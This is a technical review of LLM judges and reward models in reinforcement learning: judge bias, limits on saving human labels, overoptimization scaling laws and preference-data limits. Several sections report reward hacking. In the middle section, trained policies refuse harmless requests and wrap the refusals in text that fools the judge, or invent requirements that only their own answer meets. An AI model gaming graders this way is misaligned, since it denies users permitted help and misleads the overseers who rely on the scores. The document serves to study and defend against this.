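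Close agreement between two judges can also mean that they make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* extends the idea of self-preference from a judge's own answers to those of any model that makes similar mistakes. Across many pairings of judge and model, judges tended to give higher scores to models similar to themselves. One judge, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, graded 38 models on roughly 8,700 examples each. Models' mistakes have also become more alike as the models have improved. A majority vote among similar judges therefore fails to correct many mistakes, as it did with annotators who shared errors.

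### How many human labels a judge can save

A small set of human labels can correct the bias in a much larger set of judge verdicts, as in the earlier example about answer length. Dorner and colleagues proved how many human labels this can save when the aim is to measure a model's average score.

They assume that every answer is either good or bad and that the judge's verdict is also one of the two. Let $b$ be the share of the model's answers that are good, $a$ the share on which the judge's verdict is correct, and $\rho$ the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. The factor $\tau$ gives the number of human labels that one label is worth when the developer also has judge verdicts. For any correction method that is right on average and draws its examples at random,

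$$\tau \le \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad \text{and if } 0.5 \le a \le b, \text{ then } \rho^2 \le 0.5 \text{ and } \tau \le 2.$$

When $a \le b$, the judge is no better at grading than the model is at the task, and even unlimited verdicts from the judge can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions well, and a developer wants to estimate that figure with a standard error of two points. Without a judge, this takes $0.8 \times 0.2 / 0.02^2 = 400$ human labels. A judge that approves 85% of the good answers and rejects 60% of the bad ones is right 80% of the time. However, the squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is only 0.18, so $\tau = 1.22$ and the developer still needs about 330 human labels. The most useful judge with 80% accuracy would reject every bad answer and approve 75% of the good ones, which gives $\tau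 = 1.6$ and reduces the requirement to 250 labels. The developer cannot halve the number of labels here, because $\tau$ approaches its limit of two only as the model nears perfection.

The saving is larger if judging is much easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model raises the limit on the saving from a factor of two to a factor of four. In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the saving stayed below a factor of two except when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. With probabilities, the saving slightly exceeded a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate, but stayed below two when it judged models near or above its own level.

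Without any human labels, a judge model can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Model A answers those 80 and 5 others correctly, while model B answers the same 80 and 15 others correctly. If the judge's answers serve as the key, A loses points only on the 5 questions that A got right and the judge got wrong, so it scores 95. B loses 15 points in the same way and scores 85, even though it is more accurate.

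A judge model that usually agrees with people can still rank models in the wrong order. GPT-4 agreed with expert annotators 85% of the time on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations. A judge with that rate of agreement can overrate one model by up to 15 percentage points and underrate another by as much, so it is only certain to rank two models correctly if they are more than 30 points apart.

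The theorem is about measurement, and training can work with less accurate scores. A reward that is one point too high for every answer leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, though it would bias an estimate of the average. Random mistakes also tend to cancel over many prompts. The limit of two therefore does not restrict how good a policy can become.

Part of the argument carries over to training. A judge's bias can differ from model to model, which is why Dorner and colleagues measure it separately for each. A policy in training in effect becomes a different model every few hundred steps, so a correction based on its early answers may not fit its later ones. The theorem also applies directly when a developer wants to know whether training worked. If the policy has become better than its judge, using the judge can at most halve the number of human labels the developer needs.

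### Similar agreement, different policies

Developers usually choose a judge by how well it agrees with a trusted evaluator on a fixed set of answers. Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested whether a judge that does well on such a set also trains a better policy.

Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model whose weights OpenAI has published. It scored answers from the Tülu 3 preference data, giving about 164,000 training examples. The team fine-tuned Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores. Non-reasoning judges of 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to output a score directly. Reasoning judges of up to 8 billion parameters first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning along with its score, a process called distillation. A second stage trained them with GRPO on the reward

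$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

where $s$ is the gold score and $\hat{s}$ the judge's. A judge that is three points off gets 0.89, and one that gives no valid score gets −1.

The judges then supplied the reward for training three policies, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, on about 117,000 new prompts for up to 1,200 steps. During training, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 other prompts. The table shows each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b as Krippendorff's alpha times 100, where 100 is perfect agreement.

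| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' final scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | High |

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. With a larger judge, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later. Penalizing KL divergence from the starting model did not prevent the hacking at any of the four strengths tested with the 14-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy.

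Rubrics did not stop policies from exploiting the non-reasoning judges either. gpt-oss-120b wrote a separate rubric for each prompt, and the 14-billion-parameter judge had these rubrics during both its own training and the policy's. Its agreement rose to 89.7, slightly above that of the best reasoning judge, yet the policies still learned to exploit it. The rubrics did contain useful information, since they had raised the same model's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 before fine-tuning. But the judge still had to produce its score without writing out any of the checks they listed.

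Distillation had a large effect on the trained policies that the judges' agreement figures did not show. An 8-billion-parameter judge without distillation and a 4-billion-parameter judge with it differed by only 0.1 points in agreement, but gpt-oss-120b scored their policies very differently. Longer reasoning also helped. Judges trained on low-effort reasoning wrote about 43 tokens per verdict and were hacked more severely than those trained on medium-effort reasoning, which wrote about 200. The policies that gpt-oss-120b scored highest came from judges that wrote about 980 tokens.

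The agreement test probably missed these differences because its answers came from the same collection as the judges' training data. A policy under heavy training eventually writes answers unlike any in that collection, and a judge's reliability on ordinary answers is weak evidence of its reliability on the new ones.

### When the gold standard fails too

With the distilled reasoning judges, the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues inspected about a hundred of the Llama policy's outputs and found that it consistently got its high scores by refusing harmless requests and surrounding each refusal with text that led a judge to treat the refusal as correct.

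In early trials, the team had seen answers crafted to win a high score, so the judges' prompt already contained a warning about them. The team then rewrote the prompt to target this strategy specifically, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on a judge not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a baseline model's, the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6%, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's o3 and 85.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5. It scored lower on the benchmark's hard prompts, at 39.1%. Another Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, almost level with o3 on both. It also relied on text aimed at the judge, including invented requirements that only its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these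 requirements as part of the user's request.

The first strategy transferred less well from the Qwen policies, which scored lower on the benchmark than the Llama policy. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are also both OpenAI models, so the result doesn't show that the exploit would work on another developer's judge.

Distillation is a plausible reason why policies' exploits of the reasoning judges also fooled gpt-oss-120b, while their exploits of the other judges did not. The reasoning judges were trained to imitate how gpt-oss-120b reasons and may have picked up its weaknesses along with its strengths, so an answer that fooled the small judge would be likely to fool the large one. Liu and colleagues showed that distillation was necessary for the high scores, but did not isolate this explanation. The gold scores also don't show how much of the slow early rise was real improvement, and measuring that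 would take human ratings of the earlier answers.

The experiment is strong evidence against choosing a judge by agreement alone, and against treating a stronger model's approval as proof of quality. It is weaker evidence that the judge's competence limits how good the policy can become. The judge was manipulated, and resisting manipulation is a different ability from knowing the subject. A person who could not have written the requested essay would still notice that the policy had refused to write it.

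### Price, versions and permission

A proprietary judge also makes the developer dependent on its owner, most visibly through cost. *JudgeLM* (2023) spent about $4,000 on 100,000 judgements by GPT-4, or 4 cents each. Cost still restricts research. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of what judges need to see, dropped Claude Sonnet 5 as a fourth judge because of its cost.

Reinforcement learning needs far more verdicts than labelling a fixed dataset does. With Liu and colleagues' settings, one run of 1,200 steps would need at least 1.2 million. At 980 tokens per verdict, the judge would write about 1.2 billion tokens. Together AI's *Fine-tuning open LLM judges to outperform GPT-5.2* lists GPT-5.2's output at $14 per million tokens and gpt-oss-120b's at $0.60, so the verdicts would cost roughly $17,000 with GPT-5.2 or $720 with gpt-oss-120b, not counting the text the judge reads.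 Pairwise judging costs even more, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Liu and colleagues found that it made training take about six times as long on the same hardware.

Commercial providers commonly bar customers from using a model's outputs, including a judge's verdicts, to develop competing models. Such a term can stop a company from training on verdicts from which its model would have learned a great deal. Like price, it restricts access to the verdicts without changing the information in them. Disputes over distillation are also about who may use a model's outputs, since a student model learns the same things from them with or without the owner's permission.

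If the owner retires a judge, the developer can't get new verdicts from it but keeps the old ones and any reward model trained on them. This becomes a problem for learning once the policy has changed and the old verdicts no longer cover the kind of answers it writes. The retirement also means that nobody outside the owner's company can repeat the original training run exactly.

An unannounced change in the judge model's version can affect learning immediately. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warns that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. If a new version scores every answer one point lower, GRPO cancels the shift, provided that the same version grades the whole group. But if the new version penalizes headings that the old one rewarded, the policy starts to unlearn its use of headings. Liu and colleagues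 chose GPT-4.1 over Gemini 2.5 as their benchmark judge because its clearer versioning made results easier to reproduce.

Restricted access to a judge can also remove information from the training signal. A paid interface that returns only a written score hides the judge's probabilities. Two answers that both receive a 7 might have had expected scores of 6.8 and 7.3, and the policy could have learned from the difference. An interface may also hide the judge's reasoning. Liu and colleagues picked gpt-oss-120b partly because its reasoning is open to inspection. When other judges learned only from its scores, the policies trained with them received low ratings from gpt-oss-120b. But the better-rated policies turned out to be cheating, so it's unclear how much true quality a developer loses without the reasoning.

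### Learning past the judge

A policy can still become better at a task than the model that grades it. Suppose a judge can solve only 40% of a set of problems, but approves 70% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. A correct solution then earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.3, so the policy maximises its reward by solving every problem, far more than the judge could solve. In a modest real example, Lee and colleagues used a small PaLM 2 model as the judge and improved a policy that had started as an identical copy of it.

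The argument requires that the judge's mistakes do not depend on anything the policy can control. If some style of wrong answer wins approval 90% of the time, the best policy is to write that kind of answer. Krumdick and colleagues' results suggest that the mistakes concentrate on problems the judge can't solve, and Liu and colleagues' policies learned a style that won approval on almost any request. Whether a policy surpasses its judge may therefore depend on whether it first learns to write better answers or to fool the judge. The policies trained with non-reasoning judges did both, since their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose before falling.

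Developers can avoid dependence on a proprietary judge by using one with open weights, often with little loss of accuracy. Together AI fine-tuned several open-weight judges with DPO and compared them with GPT-5.2 before and after the fine-tuning.

| Judge | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 61.62% | – | $14.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.91% | 62.63% | $0.60 |
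| Qwen3 235B | 62.63% | 61.28% | $0.60 |

The company sells access to open models, so it has an interest in the result, and a one-point lead is too small to establish a winner. Fine-tuning made the Qwen judge slightly worse. But the figures provide no evidence that the proprietary model has learned anything about good answers that the open models have not.

A developer who holds a judge's weights can keep the version fixed, read its probabilities and reasoning, and retrain it when a policy begins to exploit it. Liu and colleagues suggest retraining judges on adversarial answers as one way to make them more robust. The customer of a proprietary judge can often change only the prompt. Liu and colleagues tried prompt changes, but these did not stop the exploit.

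## What happens when a reward model is optimised hard

Developers can retrain a judge model that a policy has learned to exploit, but in the basic pipeline they keep the scalar reward model fixed while the policy trains. The reward model therefore has to score answers that are less and less like the ones it was trained on.

### How selection favours errors

Each score can be treated as true quality plus an error. Suppose both follow a bell curve among the policy's answers, each with a standard deviation of one point, and the error is independent of the quality. This reward model ranks a random pair of answers correctly 75% of the time. Training towards the highest scores favours good answers, but also answers with large positive errors. An answer that scores four points above average has, on average, two points of extra quality and two points of error.

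Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, relate this to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They prove that with random errors like these, true quality keeps rising with the score, though more slowly than the score does, so the errors waste effort but can't make a policy worse.

Optimisation lowers answer quality only if the reward model's errors vary with the answers. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will then add length well past the point where it helps. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy exploited this pattern until training collapsed.

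### Gao and colleagues' curves

Measuring this decline takes far more human labels than researchers can usually afford, so Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues' project as their gold standard. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, held back 10,000 for testing, and trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of the labels. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold-standard model.

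They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n leaves the policy's weights alone, samples $n$ answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, which for best-of-n is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. The gain in gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

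where $\alpha$ reflects how fast true quality rises at first and $\beta$ how fast the gain erodes. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mostly to answers that have moved outside the reward model's training data.

The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ it looks like this:

| Distance $d$ | Answers sampled per prompt | Gain in gold reward |
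|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.0 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

In this example, choosing among 22,000 answers produces no better results than choosing among six. The proxy score does not reveal this, because it keeps rising roughly in proportion to $d$.

The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, and it still fitted well. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right near the start of training. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, it gives a peak of 1.36 at $d = 2.7$ and returns to zero at $d = 7.4$. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL distances can't be compared across the two methods. The two methods' gold-score curves looked much more alike when plotted against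 proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher gold peak.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and results on single prompts are erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a much higher proxy score, but its gold score was −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model also makes errors, since it scored the pothole above the sponge, which is the correct answer.

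### What moves the peak

Larger reward models reached higher peaks. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every reward model size, and $\beta$ fell smoothly as size increased. In the example above, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves it from $d = 2.7$ to $d = 4.5$.

Policy size had little effect on overoptimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence and ended with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, and they thought neither policy was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

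More training data also raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating the same data made little difference. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. A reward model's loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, compared with 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons.

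Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* and test it on more recent models. They used a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model as the gold standard to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers. They trained Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the labels, then used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. The peak gain in gold reward grew in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of labelled pairs.

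The term $\sqrt{\ln M}$ grows very slowly, from 2.5 at 600 comparisons to 3.6 at 300,000, and another tenfold increase in data would raise it only to 3.9. For the smallest proxy, a formula based on $\ln M$ fitted about equally well, so the exact form is uncertain. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse.

A simple model explains why returns diminish so quickly. Suppose the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each answer has a probability $p$ of being relevant to a given prompt. If a policy can move no further than a KL divergence of $K$ from its starting point, its average gain obeys

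$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first limit is the distance the policy may move, and the second is the amount of data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. A policy can do no better than find the best of those, and the best of many draws from a normal distribution improves only slowly as the number of draws grows. With $p = 0.01$ and 300,000 comparisons, the data can support a KL divergence of about 8.7, and doubling the data adds only 0.7.

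Aouad and colleagues assume in their model that labels give information about answers outside the dataset only through the overlap that $p$ represents, but real reward models generalise in more complicated ways. Their experiments used only best-of-n and a mathematical approximation of reinforcement learning, and they did not train a policy or use human labels.

### Why accuracy on a test set is a poor guide

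Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs it ranks correctly. As with judges, high accuracy on a fixed set of answers is weak evidence that the reward model will correctly rank the unusual answers a policy moves towards in training.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that these gaps determine how quickly a policy can learn. They measure the gaps by reward variance, the variance of the scores among answers that the current policy is likely to write. When this variance is low, changing the policy barely changes its expected reward, so the gradient that drives training is close to zero.

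Suppose the apple problem, where 3 is right and 4 is wrong, has a third possible answer that is gibberish. The policy writes 3 and 4 about equally often and almost never writes gibberish.

| | Answer of 3 | Answer of 4 | Gibberish | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.000025 |
| Second reward model | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 1 |

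The first reward model is perfectly accurate, but almost all of its score range is taken up by the low score it gives to something the policy never writes. The second wrongly scores gibberish above a wrong answer, but in simple gradient training it initially moves the policy towards the right answer 200 times as fast as the first does.

Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of a thousand, this minimum time rises tenfold. They also prove, in a simplified setting where each possible answer has its own parameter, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model only needs to separate the answers the policy actually produces.

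These results concern how fast the policy improves. With unlimited training, the first reward model would still lead the policy to the right answer, but a developer with a fixed budget would see improvement stall. GRPO is a less clear case, because it divides by the standard deviation and would therefore give one answer of 3 and one of 4 the same advantages under either model. Razin and colleagues nevertheless report that the pattern held in GRPO experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters. One possible reason is that when real differences are tiny, dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies meaningless ones.

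In some experiments, training on a proxy worked better than training on the true reward, because the proxy's scores varied more. How much a reward model's scores vary also depends on the policy being trained, so no benchmark that tests reward models alone can fully predict which is best for training.

Measured correlations are moderate. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama, each on data with a different share of the labels flipped at random. They optimised a policy against each one, then treated each reward model in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as proxies. For each proxy, they measured how much its policy raised the gold score, as a share of the gain from training directly on the gold standard. If direct training raises the score by 2 points and training on the proxy raises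 it by 1.5, the share is 75%.

More accurate proxies generally produced better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. But proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Wen and colleagues also found that which test pairs were most useful depended on the optimisation method. For PPO, accuracy was most informative when the preferred answer was near the top of the gold ranking and the rejected one was near the middle. For best-of-n, pairs from the middle and lower ranks were more informative. This fits the idea that accuracy among the best answers matters more as optimisation gets harder. Random label flips are a mild test, though, because they don't give each reward model its own consistent bias.

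*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test in which a reward model usually has to pick one good answer from four. Across 113 reward models, scores on the test correlated strongly (0.87) with the results of best-of-16 sampling on other benchmarks. But best-of-16 corresponds to a $d$ of only about 1.35, so the reward models were mostly judging ordinary answers.

Test scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 before its preference training. This starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. The weakest reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the test all produced policies about as good as the DPO version. The team reported the best checkpoint from each run,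 so the figures don't show how far quality fell if training went on too long.

Some higher-scoring reward models did worse. Results dropped sharply when the team built the reward model on Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tülu model, although both descend from the same pretrained Llama. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. A developer who downloads the test's top scorer, one of Skywork's models, therefore cannot assume that it will suit a particular policy. Malik and colleagues advise applying a good reward model's recipe to one's own model. Razin and colleagues' findings may explain the effect of lineage, since a reward model from another lineage may separate the policy's answers poorly, but Malik and colleagues did not test this.

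### A recent test with written verdicts

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied the same problem with judges that write "A" or "B" instead of giving a score. Their gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. It was right on 79% of new pairs. They used its labels to train smaller Qwen3 judges, some that gave only a verdict and others that reasoned first. The judges then compared fresh pairs of stories from a policy as it trained with DPO.

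The reasoning judges agreed with the gold standard on the fixed test more often than the verdict-only judges did, at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak gold-standard score. Accuracy also failed to predict the better policy between two versions of the same reasoning judge. The policy trained with a version that had 79.2% accuracy was better than the one trained with a later version that had 82.3%.

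In Liu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, policies trained with judges that reasoned were rated higher. But their gold standard also reasoned, while Raychev and colleagues' gave only a verdict, so some of the apparent difference in quality may reflect preferences that a judge and its gold standard share. When Raychev and colleagues had a much larger Qwen3 model compare the best stories from two pairs of policies, it chose the verdict-only side 42 times out of 80, too close to half to show which side was better. In one set of highly rated stories, 94% began with the same line.

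### What helps, and by how much

The simplest remedy is to stop training when the policy's performance peaks. Across Raychev and colleagues' eight comparisons, policies lost an average of 60 Elo points between peak and final checkpoint with verdict-only judges and 130 with reasoning judges. On the usual Elo scale, a 130-point gap means that the earlier checkpoint would win about 68% of comparisons. But the developer needs some trusted evaluation to find the peak, which can also come at very different times. With the same 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 and an 8-billion-parameter one at around step 130.

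A KL penalty may do little more than stop training early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty made the policy settle closer to the starting policy but did not measurably improve the gold reward at any given distance from it. They warn that this result could depend on their training settings. Liu and colleagues' penalties also failed to prevent exploitation of the judges.

Too strong a penalty can greatly reduce quality. Raychev and colleagues trained a policy with DPO against a verdict-only judge and varied $\beta$, which plays the same role as the penalty's weight. The policy's peak gold rating was about 360 to 380 Elo at $\beta = 0.1$ and 1,122 at $\beta = 0.002$, the weakest setting they tried. Over the period they measured, the stronger penalty mostly kept the policy from improving.

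A larger reward model can raise the peak itself. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter verdict-only judge with a 14-billion-parameter one, more than three times the policy's size, raised the peak from 1,488 to 1,719 Elo. On the usual Elo scale, a policy with that lead would win about 79% of comparisons. Among reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one, so a larger judge doesn't always produce a better result.

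Developers can also combine several reward models in an ensemble. In the first example, where quality and error vary equally, averaging four reward models with independent errors would cut the variance of the error to a quarter. An answer scoring four points above average would then really be 3.2 points better instead of 2. However, models trained on the same labels share many errors, and averaging does not reduce those errors. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that ensembles can reduce over-optimisation. According to the title of one, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

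Fresh labels address the cause more directly, because they show the reward model what the policy writes now. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a developer covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model before each one, the final gold reward becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\ln d + \beta\ln k)$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gain from optimising against a single reward model falls back to zero at $d = 7.4$. Covering the same distance in four stages, each with a new reward model, would produce a gain of 5.1, because each stage ends before its own peak. This is a calculation rather than an experimental result. It assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of stages. It also keeps $\alpha$ fixed, so replacing the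 reward model doesn't reduce the random errors that make optimisation less efficient from the start.

Later work suggests that the gains are smaller in practice. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wolf and colleagues found that repeatedly retraining the reward model slows over-optimisation but improves performance less with each round. Labels may also become less reliable as the policy improves, which happened in Stiennon and colleagues' project.

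*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes a less resource-intensive way to refresh the reward model, using the policy's internal activations to adapt it during training. This could help the reward model detect when the policy has changed, but activations don't carry new information about what people want.

### Scalar reward models or any frozen signal

Over-optimisation also occurs in DPO and similar methods, which train directly on preference labels without a scalar reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula, $d(\alpha - \beta\ln d)$, describes their results. Its gold standard was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to human-written ones. Adjusting the training objective for answer length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

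The judges in Raychev and colleagues' study gave only a letter, but many policies trained with them still peaked and then declined. A policy can also exploit a reward that involves no learned model, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues found when their programming policy exploited two simple tests. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit from the amount of data, and it applies to any method that learns from the same comparisons, whether or not the method turns them into scores.

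Any fixed signal with errors that the policy can learn to exploit therefore has this ceiling. As Li and colleagues note in *EVOLM*, scalar reward models are open to reward hacking, but replacing the number with a written verdict or a rubric does not remove the problem if the new evaluator also stays fixed. The ceiling depends on the evaluator's size, its training data and how well it suits the policy, and a developer can raise it by retraining the evaluator.

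A fixed reward signal behaves differently when it has no errors to exploit, as in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' control, which rewarded true correctness. A sound proof checker can also stay fixed throughout training, because it accepts no false proofs that a policy could use to raise its reward.

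## What rankings and single scores leave out

A correct label can still leave out information that training needs. A preference label records which answer was preferred, but not how strongly, by whom or why.

### The size of a difference

Suppose a model has two ways of answering, A and B. A is better by 1 point on 60% of prompts, and B is better by 10 points on the other 40%. A wins most comparisons, so training on rankings favours A, even though it scores 3.4 points lower on average ($0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 10$). This loss arises only when the model can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart. If it could, rankings would be enough for it to learn to use A on one kind and B on the other.

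Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove a general version of this in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. They treat a pretrained model as a fixed set of $m$ strategies and a routing step that picks one for each prompt. Post-training changes only the routing. The model has far fewer internal representations than there are possible prompts, so it can't send every prompt to its ideal strategy. They assume a labeller who can compare any two strategies on any prompt, without error and as often as the developer likes.

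For any such model and any training algorithm, the theorem states that some definition of quality exists for which

$$\frac{\text{average quality of the best reachable policy}}{\text{average quality of the trained policy}} \;\ge\; c\sqrt{m}$$

where $c$ is a constant. More labels don't help, because the algorithm already has every comparison it could ask for.

The proof divides the prompts into groups that the model's routing cannot separate. Suppose there are 100 strategies and ten equal groups, where strategy 1 is best for group 1, strategy 2 for group 2, and so on. Any mix of strategies that training produces gives at least one of those ten no more than a tenth of the weight. Say it is strategy 7, and suppose the choice matters only in group 7, where strategy 7 is worth 1 and the others practically nothing. In the other groups, every strategy is worth about 0.01, with differences just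 large enough to preserve the rankings. Always using strategy 7 would score about 0.109 on average, but the trained policy scores at most 0.019. The rankings cannot be used to detect that group 7 is the one that matters, because they would be the same if only group 3 mattered.

Zhao and colleagues also give a small example in which the best strategy never comes first. The values below are illustrative, but the rankings match theirs.

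| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total quality | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 of 6 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 6 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 of 6 |

C is the best single strategy for all three prompts, but ordinary preference training picks A because A wins the most comparisons. In the 60/40 example, B at least won outright on some prompts.

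The theorem guarantees that a bad case exists, but it doesn't show that such cases are common. In the proof, effectively nothing the model could learn about a prompt helps predict which group the prompt belongs to. But real prompts with a lot at stake, such as a question about a drug dose, often look different from other prompts.

### When noisy labels reveal more

Imperfect labels can carry information about how much better one option is than another, which perfect labels lack. In the 60/40 example, labellers who err exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts would choose A 73% of the time where it leads by 1 point and almost never where it trails by 10. A would then win 44% of all comparisons, and training would correctly favour B.

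This only partly solves the problem. If B's large lead covered 30% of prompts instead of 40%, A would win 51% of comparisons but be 2.3 points worse on average. A developer could instead collect many labels on each prompt and estimate the size of the gaps from how often people disagree. But Zhao and colleagues doubt that labellers' inconsistency reliably reflects the strength of their preferences, and the developer would also have to know how inconsistency and strength are related.

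Some kinds of noise provably don't help at all. Suppose an answer of quality $a$ beats one of quality $b$ with probability $a/(a+b)$. Qualities of 0.9 and 0.1 on one prompt then give a 90% win rate, and so do 0.009 and 0.001 on another, so we can't tell from the labels which prompt matters more. In this setting, the worst-case ratio grows in proportion to $m$.

### Why careful strategies suffer most

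A strategy that does fairly well everywhere, like C in the table, can lose many individual comparisons. Zhao and colleagues argue that backtracking, where a model stops to check and revise its reasoning, is such a strategy. It makes every answer longer, though only some need the extra checking.

For example, suppose a direct style solves 80% of problems, and a backtracking style solves those and another 15%. If labellers prefer the shorter answer when both are correct, they will choose the direct style in 80% of comparisons and the backtracking style in 15%. Training on these rankings would favour the direct style, whereas training on a reward for correct answers would favour backtracking, which solves 95% of the problems.

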